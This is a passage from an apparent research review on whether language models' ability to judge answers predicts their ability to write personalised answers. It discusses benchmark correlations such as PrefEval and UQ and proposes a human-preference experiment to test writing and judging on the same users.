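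The team ranked 23 models by judging ability and compared the results with the models' Chatbot Arena rankings. The correlation was 0.86 or 0.89, depending on which model supplied the answer key. But IFEval alone, a program-checked test of simple instructions such as formatting rules, reached 0.92. General ability may therefore explain much of the link between judging and writing, and it is weak evidence of whether a model can adapt to a particular user. The team also warns that developers could fine-tune a model to judge well without improving what it writes.

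*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that, across three datasets, neither a model's general ability nor the safety of its own answers consistently predicted how well it judged safety. The judges had to apply a particular definition of safety, which arguably resembles judging by one user's values more than choosing a generally better answer does.

Results on hard factual questions are mixed. In *UQ* (2025), which uses questions that nobody had yet answered, models' ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them as models got stronger. But OpenAI's o3 was better at checking answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was better at producing them.

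Earlier work emphasised the opposite problem. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answers a question correctly and then marks the same answer wrong. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models learn to generate more easily than to understand, whereas people usually find generating harder. In one of its tests of understanding, a model selects the right answer from a set, much as in a test of reward models. Later results, such as those in *UQ*, show that models can be better at either generating or judging answers, depending on the task.

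### Has anyone tested both on the same users?

PrefEval comes closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of test, because its writing and multiple-choice tasks use the same preferences and questions. Accuracy on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.73 across combinations of six models, five prompting methods and up to twelve conversation lengths.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using the quicker choice task as a stand-in for the writing task. The correlation between the two is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it pools results across models, prompts and conversation lengths. Long conversations make both tasks harder and reminders make both easier, which would produce a correlation even if the models that did best at writing weren't the ones that did best at choosing. Each user also has only one invented preference, so the test can't show what happens when values and style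 conflict.

Other benchmarks cover part of the comparison:

- *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) has a "generative" setting, but the model writes nothing in it. The testers calculate how likely the model would be to write each of four prepared answers, adjust for length and count the likeliest as its choice. This shows which of the four it favours, not what it would have said.
- Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, start from 1,000 real interactions with a Chinese AI assistant. They ask both whether a user profile improves a reward model's judgments and whether it improves an assistant's answers. But the profiles cover things like age, region, education and type of device, not moral or religious values, and the reward model that grades the assistants reads the same profile.
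- *Personalized RewardBench* shares its questions and users with LaMP-QA, so the two could be combined, but so far they have mostly covered different models.

No study seems to have tested the same models as writers and as judges for the same users, with values and style varied separately. The following experiment would do so:

1. Recruit a few hundred people and ask about their values and style preferences. Choose them so that each value is equally common among people who like short and long answers.
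2. Have at least 20 models write answers for these people. Each model writes with no profile, with only the relevant preferences and with the full profile.
3. Have the same models rank prepared answers to the same questions, with the same three amounts of information. Several other models should write the prepared answers, in all four combinations of value and style.
4. Let the people choose between the prepared answers, and between what each model wrote with and without their profile. They shouldn't know which is which, and each person needs to see only a sample.

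The people's own choices would replace both the LLM judge and the labels derived from a profile. Answers written without a profile would be the baseline. With 20 models, a rank correlation between writing and judging would have to exceed about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level.

The testers could also check whether a model writes well for the same users and questions for which it ranks answers correctly. Some questions make both writing and ranking easier, which would exaggerate the connection. *Do Before You Judge* (2025), a study of factual questions, deals with a similar problem by calculating the correlation between answering and judging while controlling for whether the judged answer was correct. Here, the testers could control for how strongly the person preferred one prepared answer.

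If a model ranked well with the full profile but wrote poorly, developers could have it write several answers and pick the best one. If it ranked and wrote well with only the relevant preferences but did both badly with the full profile, they should work on selecting those preferences from the profile. If it ranked badly but wrote well, its score on a benchmark like EVALUESTEER would understate the quality of the answers users would get.
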